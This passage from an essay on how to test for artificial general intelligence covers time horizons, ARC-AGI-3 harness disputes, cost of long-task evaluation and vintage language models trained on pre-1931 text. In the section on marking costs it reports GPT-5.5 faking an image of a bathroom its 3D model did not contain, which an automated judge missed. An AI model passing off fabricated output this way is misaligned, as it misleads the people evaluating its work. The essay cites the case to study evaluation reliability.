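The worst case is also very pessimistic, because it assumes that a system able to do almost everything in 2026 can do nothing that comes later. Let *g* be its failure rate on new work. The overall rate is then at most

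(1 − *q*) × 1% + *q* × *g*,

and if *g* is below one half, this stays below one half for every value of *q*. Someone who claims that the system will always be able to do most work does not need to assume that it will succeed at every new job. They need to assume only that, in every later year, it can do more than half of the work that has appeared since the test, and that changes in the old work do not count too heavily against it. That is a much weaker bridging assumption than an "every job" definition requires, though a test on the work of 2026 gives no direct measurement of *g*.

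### Ngo's t-AGI

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a different limit in a 2023 post, *Clarifying and predicting AGI*. He called a system a *t-AGI* if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who are given time *t* per task. A one-minute AGI would have to do tasks such as answering questions about a short text. A one-hour AGI would have to do well on exams and write short articles, and a one-month AGI would have to carry out large projects. The definition provides a series of thresholds instead of a single one.

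Ngo thought that a one-year AGI would have to be better than people at practically everything, because people can split most longer projects into parts that take less than a year. Research that takes a decade is usually a series of shorter studies. If he is right, an examiner never has to test tasks of unlimited length.

But the definition limits how long a task may take, not which tasks count. "Most cognitive tasks" isn't tied to a date, so it has the same two readings as the charter's "economically valuable work". A system that qualifies as a one-hour AGI in 2026 might not qualify in 2045, if experts do different tasks by then.

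Limiting a definition to short tasks may still keep a test result valid for longer. Recognising a face or summarising a page will probably be much the same task in 2045 as it is now, whereas the year-long projects of 2045 may use methods and institutions that do not exist yet. However, performance on short tasks is weaker evidence that a system can do a whole job. An air traffic controller gives each instruction in a few seconds, and a system could be excellent at individual instructions without being able to keep forty aircraft apart for a whole shift.

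### METR's time horizons

METR measures something similar on actual systems. It takes tasks that skilled people have completed, mostly in software, cybersecurity and machine learning, and records how long the people needed. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve for the chance of success. If *t* is the time a person needs, the curve is

*P*(success) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>),

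where *β* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The number *h* is the system's 50 percent time horizon, because at *t* = *h* the chance of success is one half. When *β* is 1, a system with a horizon of four hours has a two-thirds chance on tasks of two hours and an 80 percent chance on tasks of one hour.

In January 2026, METR listed a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. In May, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

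A 16-hour time horizon on METR's tasks does not make a system a 16-hour AGI in Ngo's sense. The horizon is the task length at which a system fails half the time, and METR's tasks come from a few technical fields, while Ngo's definition covers most cognitive work. METR also compares the system's success with how long the tasks take people, whereas Ngo requires the system to do better than most experts.

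Outside those technical fields, length may not be a good measure of difficulty. The Center for AI Safety tried to calculate horizons for the Remote Labor Index from the times freelancers had reported, and found that the curve fitted badly. Success did not fall as projects got longer, and if anything rose slightly. The systems failed at some work that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music or trying out a video game, but finished in minutes some digital art and programming that would have taken a person hours. This may change as success rates rise from their present low level. Until it does, success on day-long tasks does not show that a system can also do minute-long ones, so an examiner who wants to establish *t*-AGI has to test shorter times separately.

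### The cost of testing longer tasks

METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, because too few of those tasks are that long. The amount of human work that long tasks require helps explain the shortage. The table shows how much work it would take to compare a system with three experts on each of 300 tasks, counting a working year as 2,000 hours.

| Time allowed for each task | Hours of expert work | Working years |
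|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 900 | 0.5 |
| 16 hours | 14,400 | 7 |
| 1 working month (167 hours) | 150,300 | 75 |
| 1 working year | 1,800,000 | 900 |

Three experts per task is a small sample for a definition that requires a system to beat "most" experts. Even so, cost alone need not rule out the test in the last row. The freelancers in the Remote Labor Index charged about $21 an hour on average, and at that rate 1.8 million hours would cost around $37 million. Lawyers and engineers would charge several times as much, but a government or a large AI company could afford it.

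Finding the people and waiting for the results would be harder. Mazeika and colleagues partly avoided this by buying finished work. They paid an average of $41 per sample for projects that had originally cost an average of $633, and they did not have to wait for anyone to do them. An examiner could likewise buy the records of year-long projects that ended in 2026. Some results still take time to appear. Mazeika and colleagues excluded search engine optimisation, for instance, because evaluators would have had to wait to see whether it had worked. A system tested on running a shop would have to run it through the Christmas season, and the developer may have replaced the system twice before the accounts are ready.

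Marking the work also takes a lot of expert time. For GDPval, experts took more than an hour over each comparison, and each model needed nine comparisons on each of the 220 tasks, or about 2,000 hours per model. Automatic marking would be far cheaper, but the Center for AI Safety found that its automated judge gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9 percent, while human judges gave it 6.25 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that its 3D model did not contain. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software, which current AI systems are still weak at operating. The automated judge did rank the systems in nearly the right order, so it may be good enough to show progress, but not to decide whether a system has reached a threshold.

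If horizons doubled every four months, which is close to recent estimates, they would grow from 16 hours to a working year in seven doublings, or 28 months. The expert time needed for each task would double at the same rate. Anyone who wants to test for one-year AGI therefore has to start collecting year-long tasks well before any system can do them.

### The objection that no benchmark covers everything

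Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Emily Bender and colleagues made a more basic criticism in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). The title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. He walks through rooms full of particular things until he reaches a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside.

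Raji and colleagues wrote about ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tests, which many researchers had treated as measures of general progress in vision and language understanding. They argued that any such collection is finite, and that particular people assemble it for particular purposes, often from whatever material is at hand. It therefore cannot represent vision or language in general, and a high score on it does not show a general ability. They recommended using benchmarks to measure performance on the specific tasks included, alongside other methods such as studying a system's errors.

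This objection succeeds against a claim that GDPval measures general intelligence, but a definition limited to work that exists on a fixed date has a narrower scope. The paid work of 2026 is an enormous but bounded collection, and a random sample can represent it statistically. If an examiner reports that a system fails on less than 1 percent of that work, the result applies only to that work.

The objection still applies to the choice of the list, because random sampling cannot correct for work the list leaves out. OpenAI chose to limit GDPval to digital occupations in large sectors, and anyone listing the work of 2026 would have to decide whether to include unpaid care, crime or jobs outside the United States. Aguilera Briones argues that an examiner should also consider who wrote a standard and what they stand to gain, since a standard is less independent if its author profits from a particular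 verdict, though that does not make it wrong. OpenAI wrote GDPval and sells systems that the benchmark tests, although a competitor's model scored highest in the first results.

Many people also expect a "general" system to cope with an unfamiliar job, as a new employee does in the first few months. But a system could pass every task on a list from 2026 because its developers had trained it thoroughly on that kind of work, and the examiner could not tell from the result whether it could learn anything else.

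## Tests of learning unfamiliar work

An examiner could also test learning directly, by giving a system an unfamiliar task and measuring how quickly it learns. This would not require a list of future jobs. If a system learns unfamiliar work about as well as people do, one might expect it to learn the jobs of 2045 when they appear, as people will have to.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

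The AI researcher François Chollet built a definition on this idea in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). In the wording that Goldfeder and colleagues quote, he measures intelligence by "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks, with respect to priors, experience ...". Priors are what a system knows before it starts on a task. Experience is the practice it gets on the task, and generalization difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what that practice covers. In a much simplified form of his mathematics, a system's intelligence on a task it has learned is

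*GD*/(*P* + *E*),

where *GD* is the generalization difficulty, *P* the priors and *E* the experience. The system's overall intelligence is an average of this over many tasks.

Skill alone therefore shows little about intelligence. Suppose two people play a new card game equally well after an hour, but one of them already knew a hundred similar games. The other is more intelligent by this measure because she reached the same level with less prior knowledge. Chollet defined all three quantities using the lengths of the shortest computer programs that produce certain results. No general procedure can find those lengths, so a practical test has to use substitutes.

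Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of such tests. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A single skill that a system learns less efficiently than humans do would refute the claim that it meets this definition, but no set of tests could cover every skill and verify the claim.

### What a player of ARC-AGI-3 does

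The first two versions of the ARC Prize Foundation's test were puzzles with coloured grids. The solver had to work out a rule from a few examples. The third version, described in the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn the player can press one of a few keys, undo the last move or click on a cell, and nothing changes until the player acts.

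An AI system is told only that it is playing a game and should win. It has to try actions, work out what they do, guess what counts as winning, and then carry out a plan. In one game, it has to get through a maze with guards and moving patrols. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. People can finish most of the games in a few minutes, and the designers aimed for a limit of about 20 minutes.

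The designers tried to make earlier knowledge as useless as possible. The games contain no words, numbers, recognisable objects or conventions such as green for "go". The designers also considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. Only 25 of the 135 games are public, and the private ones mostly work differently.

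The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If the median person who completed a level took *h* actions and the AI takes *a*, the AI scores

(*h*/*a*)<sup>2</sup>

for that level, with a small bonus for beating the median. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the median person gets 25 percent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 percent. Later levels carry more weight, and unfinished levels score zero.

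ARC Prize often states that humans can solve 100 percent of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. So 100 percent means that some people can solve each game, but a typical person would score much less. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records of play that the average tester scored 48 percent.

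Counting actions is a reasonable substitute for *E* in Chollet's ratio, but it leaves out *P*. A model that had practised on a million similar games would need few actions to learn another, and nobody could tell from its score that it had practised. The test measures what Chollet had in mind only if the games are unfamiliar to the model.

### From 0.5 percent to 99.9 percent

When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. By the end of July, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8 percent and Claude Opus 5 about 30 percent. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the new model scored 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another.

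A harness is the software around a model that shows it each new picture and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness keeps none of a model's thinking from one move to the next except any notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning and condenses the game record when it grows long. The table shows Astra's scores with each harness at several settings for how much it reasons before a move.

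| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 percent | 96.7 percent |
| Low | 17.5 percent | 98.0 percent |
| Medium | 38.6 percent | 98.4 percent |
| High | 54.8 percent | 99.9 percent |
| Maximum | 62.7 percent | 98.6 percent |

OpenAI had noticed the problem in July. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game from scratch each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the old moves instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

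Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the complaint that Astra's top score relied on proprietary software that rival developers cannot use. This is a good reason not to rank companies by that score, but a weaker reason to doubt that Astra learned the games. People who play them also remember what they were just thinking, and remembering one's own thoughts does not reveal how a game works.

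Other harnesses do supply part of the strategy. ARC Prize hired researchers to design harnesses around three of the public games, then tested them on the rest. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 percent on a version of one game but stayed at 0 on another, because people had supplied a strategy that happened to suit the first game. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for Claude Opus 5 with the software developer's own harness, and the result is hard to interpret for the same reason. ARC Prize advises against treating self-reported scores as evidence of progress towards AGI.

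The 99.9 percent score is therefore better evidence of whether Astra can learn these games, and the 62.7 percent score is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models. Many reports mixed the two kinds of score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. But a person who had to play that way, with no memory of her thoughts except her notes, might do badly too.

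In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that a newer version had reached 100 percent. That would be a gain of a tenth of a point if the model used the Provider Adapter, or a very large gain if it used the Standard harness.

With the Provider Adapter, Astra beat the median person on 96 percent of levels and took about half as many actions on average. The foundation had expected AI systems to keep needing many more actions than people, even in games they could solve. Chollet's ratio leaves out money, which would matter to an employer, and Astra cost much more than people did. A run at high effort cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, whereas ARC Prize had paid people roughly $13 to attempt a game and another $5 if they finished it.

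Chollet said in advance that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. ARC Prize kept to that view in September and called Astra a step change. It did not call the model AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the real world lacks.

### Practising for a test of the unfamiliar

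A developer can train a model for a type of puzzle even if every puzzle in the test is new. The developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning, then repeat this millions of times. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that models were trained for the puzzles in the first two versions of its ARC test, whether or not anyone intended it. It noticed a clue in the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which translated numbers into colours using the code from ARC puzzles, though its instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the code.

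A narrow system can do well on a test of this kind. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, tiny by current standards, which the company trained from scratch on ARC data alone. The model solved about 76 percent of the public evaluation puzzles in the first version, though nobody would expect it to learn an office job. Training it and producing the answers took a little over four hours on a single chip. It scored only about 17 percent on the second version, which has the same format but harder rules.

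The private games of ARC-AGI-3 are the foundation's main defence, and there is some evidence that they differ from the public ones. ARC Prize (2026) reports that the developer of a winning entry in one of its competitions found results on the public games to be a poor guide to the competition score. But all the games share one format, and a developer could build thousands of its own. Outsiders cannot inspect Astra's training data, so they cannot tell how much of its quick learning came from earlier practice.

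### Chollet's stopping rule

Because developers keep catching up with each version, Chollet has proposed making new ones until people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. At that point, he suggests, AGI is here. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) reports that the foundation was working on a fourth version in March and planned a fifth, and that the field can declare AGI once the foundation runs out of gaps to test.

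This rule is attractive partly because people look for failures on purpose. A random sample of tasks gives a good estimate of how often a system fails, but it will probably miss a rare failure that a determined opponent would find. The rule also works without a list of jobs.

However, the claim that nobody can devise such a task covers every task anyone might ever think of, so even a year without a good example would not prove it, although a single one would refute it. To apply the rule, someone would have to limit the search. For example, a foundation could offer a large prize for any task that nine out of ten ordinary people can do and the best AI system cannot, and close the contest after six months. If nobody won, the result would be definite, though a cleverer entrant might still have succeeded if the contest had run longer.

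Google has organised a similar search, though not to settle whether AGI has arrived. *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* presents a test of 544 elementary questions, one of which asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Models have to answer such questions, and slight variations of them, correctly every time. Google also invited the public to submit everyday questions that current models get wrong, with a deadline of 15 December. If people can still supply plenty of these questions, the rule has not been satisfied, even though AI systems have mastered ARC-AGI-3.

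The rule is less useful as a guide to work. It covers only what people find easy, and heart surgery is not easy for anyone. A system could therefore satisfy the rule without being able to learn surgery, while another might do every paid job and still fail because of one odd picture puzzle. One could reply that a surgeon's training consists of many small steps, each fairly easy for someone who has mastered the earlier ones, but then the examiner has to assume that a system that can learn each step can learn the whole profession.

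### An undisclosed job

*How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, by the computer scientist Andrew Ng, proposes a test much closer to employment, called the Turing-AGI Test. A judge designs several days of work, which an AI system or a skilled professional does on a computer with a web browser and video calls. The judge might train the candidate as a call centre operator, then give feedback as the candidate takes calls. Nobody tells the candidate beforehand what the job will be. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

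The secrecy keeps developers from tuning their models to the test. Ng also wants the judge to be free to probe in any direction, as in Turing's original test. Unlike a game on a small grid, the Turing-AGI Test can include a trainer's instructions, awkward customers and a supervisor's corrections, all of which a new employee has to deal with.

A job can be secret and still be familiar to the AI, though. A language model has probably read many training manuals for call centres, so it could pass using what it already knows. The judge could avoid this by inventing a job. For example, the judge could make up a ferry company with its own fares, safety rules and booking system, and teach both the AI and a group of people to run its complaints desk. The model could not have read the company's rules, because they did not exist when its developer trained it. It would still have read about complaints,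 as have most people who start such a job.

Passing on one job would show little about other jobs, so the judge would have to test a fair number of them. The test also covers only what a newcomer can learn in a few days, which includes many tasks but not a skilled trade.

### Speed of adaptation

Goldfeder and colleagues would drop the word "general" and aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning AI that can adapt to outperform people at anything people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They prefer measuring how quickly it learns new skills to testing an endless list of skills one by one.

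Their definition is close to Chollet's, but they reject his view that people should be the standard of comparison. They also argue for using different systems for different jobs, such as one AI to fold proteins and another to fold laundry.

An examiner who measures learning speed still has to choose tasks. Suppose one system learns nine tasks in a day each and never learns the tenth, while another needs ten days for every task. The first is faster on most tasks, but only the second learns them all. To say which adapts better, the examiner has to decide how much the tenth task matters. The examiner also has to decide whether to measure speed in time or in examples. A system that learns from a million examples in an hour takes little time but needs many examples, and the number of examples is what matters in a new job where only 50 cases have occurred.

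Goldfeder and colleagues do not supply a test or say how to decide which tasks are useful. An examiner could measure average speed on a sample of new tasks. People would then be a useful standard after all, because the examiner could set a time limit for each task by requiring a system to be at least as fast as a beginner with the same instruction.

### A battery of ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the test on which GPT-5 scored 57 percent. The test measures the mental abilities that people use in all kinds of work, instead of giving a system unfamiliar work. It covers ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over about a century by studying which scores on mental tests tend to rise and fall together. Each ability counts for 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

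| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Two of the ten abilities are directly relevant to learning. On-the-spot reasoning includes working out an unstated rule from feedback, which is a small version of what an ARC-AGI-3 player does. Long-term memory storage is the ability to retain what was recently learned, and both models scored zero on it. A system with full marks on the other nine would score 90 percent but forget each day's training by the next morning. Someone who wants to know whether a system can learn a job should therefore look at the separate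 scores, not the total.

Goldfeder and colleagues object that human cognition is not general, so matching it cannot amount to general intelligence. They also argue that the definition is needlessly narrow. These objections are mostly about the word "general" and would not matter to an employer who wanted a machine with the abilities of an educated adult.

A more serious difficulty is that the theory describes how abilities vary among people. Psychologists can test a person's memory with a short list of words because people who do well on the list usually remember other things well too. A machine might repeat the list perfectly but forget a conversation, and the ten abilities that describe people well may not describe machines. Davis raised a similar objection to using job exams.

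Hendrycks and colleagues state that their score does not directly predict automation, because it leaves out the specialised knowledge that jobs require. A well-educated adult also lacks this knowledge until someone teaches it to them.

### From unfamiliar tasks to future occupations

All these proposals rely on the assumption that success at learning unfamiliar tasks now predicts success at learning future occupations. The ten-ability battery also relies on the assumption that the abilities it tests are the ones that learning requires.

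This assumption is more promising than the one behind a test of existing work, because someone who starts a job in 2045 will have to explore, ask questions, make mistakes and improve, as a candidate in Ng's test does. The assumption can also be fairly weak, since a claim about *most* work only requires a failure rate below one half on new work. A test with 50 invented jobs would give an estimate of that rate, but only for the kinds of jobs that people in 2026 can invent.

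The uneven abilities of AI systems are one reason for doubt. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage, a combination that would be extraordinary in a healthy adult. A more recent example is GPT-6.2 Astra, which reportedly scored 100 percent on the ARC-AGI-3 games. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports its result on a test of finding and using figures in real spreadsheets and reports. By OpenAI's own count, the model answered 62.5 percent of the questions correctly on all five attempts. That standard is strict, and people would also slip sometimes. Still, someone who knew only the model's perfect score on the games would probably have expected it to do better at ordinary office work.

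Length is a second problem. People can finish most ARC-AGI-3 games in a few minutes, whereas a profession may take 10,000 hours to learn, 30,000 times as long as even a 20-minute game. A model can get through a game with notes and a condensed record of its moves, but it is far from clear that these would preserve what a nurse learns in five years on a ward, much of which she could not put into words. However, AI systems may need less practice than people, since they start with more medical knowledge than any student.

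Training aimed at the test can add to both problems. Preparing a model for short games makes it look better at learning in general than it is, and nobody can prepare a model in the same way for occupations that do not exist yet.

Researchers could check part of the assumption now by measuring how quickly 20 models learn unfamiliar games and invented jobs, then teaching all of them a dozen real occupations over several months. The short tests would deserve more trust if the models that learned fastest also did the real work best. If the two rankings were nearly unrelated, even a perfect score on the games would be almost no evidence of how well a model would do real jobs.

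### How far the comparison with people goes

Defenders of these tests can point out that we already make the same assumption about people. Nobody has tested children born in 2026 on the jobs of 2045, but few people doubt that most of them will be able to learn some of those jobs. We also call people generally intelligent on much less evidence than critics demand of machines.

The physicist David Deutsch offers a theoretical reason for this confidence in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he calls people "universal explainers". He draws an analogy with computers. An adding machine can only add, but a machine with a few basic operations and enough memory can run any program that any other computer can run. Deutsch believes that the ability to create explanations is universal in a similar way, so anyone who can invent and criticise explanations can come to understand anything that can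 be understood. Such minds differ in speed and memory, but people can extend both with tools. If he is right, humans could come to understand any future occupation, and so could an AI system that was also a universal explainer.

Deutsch's theory describes what would follow if a system had the universal ability, but it doesn't give the examiner a test for whether a particular system has it. In its notes on the games, Astra invented a compact notation for each game's objects and rules and used it to plan its moves, which looks a good deal like forming an explanation. But a system might also do this by recombining patterns from its training, and 55 small games would not reveal the limits of what it could do that way.

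When LeCun, one of Goldfeder's co-authors, denied that people are general, Hassabis argued that a brain can in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Elon Musk agreed. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have little of any of these and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever, but who plays poorly by the standard of current computers.

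This dispute matters less for future work than it seems to, because human jobs have to be jobs that people can learn. People could be as specialised as Goldfeder and colleagues believe and still be able to do the human jobs of 2045.

But that also limits how far the comparison applies to AI. We are confident that children will be able to learn future jobs partly because employers will go on designing jobs around people. They may have no reason to design them around a system from 2026, and if Togelius is right, the jobs that remain for people will be the ones machines do badly. We are also confident because generation after generation has learned work that its grandparents had never heard of, and a child born today has much the same kind of brain. We have no such record for a new AI model, since its developer may have built and trained it quite differently from the last one.

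The comparison with people is a good answer to anyone who refuses to call a system general until it has passed every possible test, since no person meets that standard either. But it doesn't justify interpreting an AI system's score the way we would a person's. An employer can infer a lot from a job applicant who masters an unfamiliar game in ten minutes, because the employer knows how people who learn quickly tend to perform later. Nobody yet knows this about machines. Observing models as they learn new occupations year after year would gradually provide that evidence. Researchers may be able to get some of it sooner by taking vintage language models, which are trained only on text from up to a chosen year, and testing them on work that came later.

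## Historical tests with models that know nothing after a chosen year

Researchers can train a vintage language model only on text from 1930 or earlier and test it now on kinds of work that appeared between 1931 and 2026. That work is new to the model, but an examiner today can look it up, collect its training manuals and hire people who do it. Researchers therefore don't have to keep a system from 2026 until 2045 to see how it copes with later work.

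Historical tests could estimate *g*, the failure rate on new work. Anyone who claims that an AI can do "most" work is assuming that *g* is below one half. A model that knows nothing after 1930 could be tested on a sample of work from the nearly one hundred years since.

### talkie and its modern twin

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) presented talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model that they believed was the largest vintage model so far. They trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English from before 1931, taken from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. They chose that date because earlier works are out of copyright in the United States.

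They also trained a second model with the same architecture and amount of computation as talkie, but on modern web text. On average, talkie scored lower than the modern model, though the two were similar on basic language understanding and numeracy. Leaving out questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap on knowledge tests.

To see how far talkie anticipated the future, the researchers took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the New York Times and measured how surprising each one was to the model. If the model gives a description the probability *P*, its surprise is

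−log<sub>2</sub>(*P*) / (length of the description in bytes).

For example, a 100-byte description with a probability of 2<sup>−120</sup> has a surprise of 1.2 bits per byte. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, ran a similar test on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. They had built their own vintage model, TypewriterLM, with a 1913 cutoff. The surprise of the vintage models rose around their cutoffs, while that of a modern model, Llama 3.1, stayed flat, so the rise isn't explained by recent events being harder for every model to predict. The rise matches a model's cutoff only approximately, and Luo and colleagues warn that it cannot rule out that some later text got into the training data.

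A model's surprise at later events also measures how well it anticipated them, whereas a new job requires the ability to learn. A clerk from 1930 would have been astonished by the moon landing but could have learned to use a photocopier in an afternoon. If Popper was right that nobody can foresee all later knowledge, it would be unreasonable to demand this of a general AI system.

Some of talkie's forecasts suggest that its knowledge isn't really that of 1930 either. *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, published by The Decoder, reports the model's prediction that steamships will connect London and New York in ten days by 2026, although the fastest liners were already crossing the Atlantic in less than five days in 1930. The model's training text includes many older books, and its knowledge may be closer to an average of them than to what a well-informed person knew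 in 1930.

### A programming test for a model from 1930

The experiment that came closest to testing models on later work used HumanEval, a set of short programming problems in Python, a language first released in 1991. Levine and colleagues gave these problems to vintage models of several sizes, whose training data contained nothing about electronic computers. The prompt included a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples. A problem counted as solved if at least one of a model's 100 attempts worked.

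The vintage models solved far fewer problems than modern models of the same design, which were trained on code from the web, but improved slowly and steadily with scale. Every correct program was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to an example. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the decoder. It copied the encoder and changed one plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions.

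It may, but the 100 attempts make it hard to tell. If a model has a chance *p* of success on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>100</sup>,

which is 63 percent when *p* is 1 percent, and 95 percent when *p* is 3 percent. A model that copied the example and altered a character at random would sometimes make the right change. Researchers could distinguish luck from understanding by counting how often the model made this change and how often it made equally small wrong ones.

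The test also had no human comparison. Someone from 1930 would probably have done badly too if shown a page of Python functions with no explanation of what a computer is and no feedback on their attempts. Human programmers learn from textbooks, teachers and error messages.

A poor result from talkie also shows little about larger models. Luo and colleagues found that talkie scored 49.8 percent on HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with about an eighth as many parameters, scored 48.8 percent. Nobody would have expected GPT-2 XL to learn a new occupation, even though it was trained on modern text.

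Levine and colleagues planned to release a successor at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, in summer 2026. In mid-September their page still listed the release as a plan. They estimate that they can collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Repeating the Python test on models of that size would show whether the slow improvement continues.

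### Rediscovering relativity

In February 2026, Hassabis proposed a more ambitious test: train a model only on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

A protocol known as the Einstein Test develops this idea into a procedure with four steps:

1. The developers give a testing team the system's architecture, its specification and its training procedure.
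2. A committee of experts chooses a historical breakthrough, which the developers don't know in advance, and assembles the knowledge available before it. The system may train on this material and nothing else.
3. The testing team explains which problems scientists of the time could not solve, without hinting at the solution.
4. Experts act as research assistants. If the system asks for an experiment, they supply the result, provided that scientists of the period had it or could have obtained it. If the experiment was not feasible then, the system may propose another approach, and the experts have to see that someone carries it out.

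The system passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical discovery or goes beyond it. The protocol does not specify how much time the system gets or how many breakthroughs it must reproduce.

The third step is hard to do without giving away part of the answer. For special relativity, Einstein's theory of 1905, the protocol suggests asking the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. But time dilation is a conclusion of the theory, and nobody had observed it in 1905.

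The choice of year can give away even more of the answer. By 1911, Einstein had published special relativity and the principle that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. Mathematicians had also developed the geometry he would need for general relativity. A model with Hassabis's 1911 cutoff would therefore start near where Einstein was that year, while a model with a 1904 cutoff would have much more to discover. In either case, the organisers choose gravity because they know the problem had a solution. A physicist in 1911 had to choose among many open problems without knowing which had solutions.

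Michael Hla ran a small version of the experiment, called Machina Mirabilis. According to AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?*, he trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters on roughly 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, with references to later physics filtered out, and tested whether it could work out quantum mechanics.

The model, also known as GPT-1900, was probably too weak for either outcome to mean much. In tests by Luo and colleagues, its base version got 23.9 percent of a set of difficult school science questions right. Most such questions have four options, so guessing would do about as well. A model at that level would be very unlikely to reinvent quantum mechanics, whatever its cutoff. An apparent success would also be suspect, because Hla taught the model to follow instructions by training it on answers that modern language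 models had written freely, and these could have given it some knowledge of modern physics.

*AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, tests existing models instead of vintage ones, using landmark discoveries restated as puzzles with the technical terms removed. This is much cheaper than building a vintage model, and it tests systems that people use. But those systems were usually trained on text about the discoveries, so a correct answer may show only that a model recognised the discovery despite the rewording.

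Even if no later knowledge leaked into the training data, an Einstein Test would provide little evidence about whether a system can learn ordinary work. Almost every accountant, nurse and physicist would fail it, yet they can learn their jobs. A system that passed would have achieved something extraordinary in a field where a few equations can settle the matter, but it might still be very bad at handling customer complaints. The test is better suited to claims about scientific creativity than to claims about all or most jobs.

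### An imaginary course in Fortran

A historical test of an ordinary occupation might look like the following, which is an illustration and not an experiment that anyone has run.

Suppose researchers have a model with a 1930 cutoff that can follow instructions and retain what it learns. They teach it computer programming, which became an occupation after the Second World War. They give it the primer that IBM published in 1957 for beginners in Fortran, an early programming language, along with exercises and a teacher's corrections. The model then has to write 50 programs of the kind employers needed at the time, such as one that calculates a payroll. The researchers run the programs to check whether they work.

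Thirty adults who have never programmed take the same course. They have an advantage because they grew up with computers. To see how large this advantage is, the researchers might look for records of how trainees did in the 1950s. The model also attempts the 50 programs before the course begins. If it can write any of them, its training text probably contains something about Fortran.

If the model does badly, it may be because programming is new to it or because it learns poorly in general. To find out which, the researchers can also teach it bookkeeping, which existed in 1930, and give both courses to a modern twin. The table uses invented results to show the percentage of final tasks on which each model does at least as well as the median human beginner.

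| | Bookkeeping | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Model with a 1930 cutoff | 70 | 40 |
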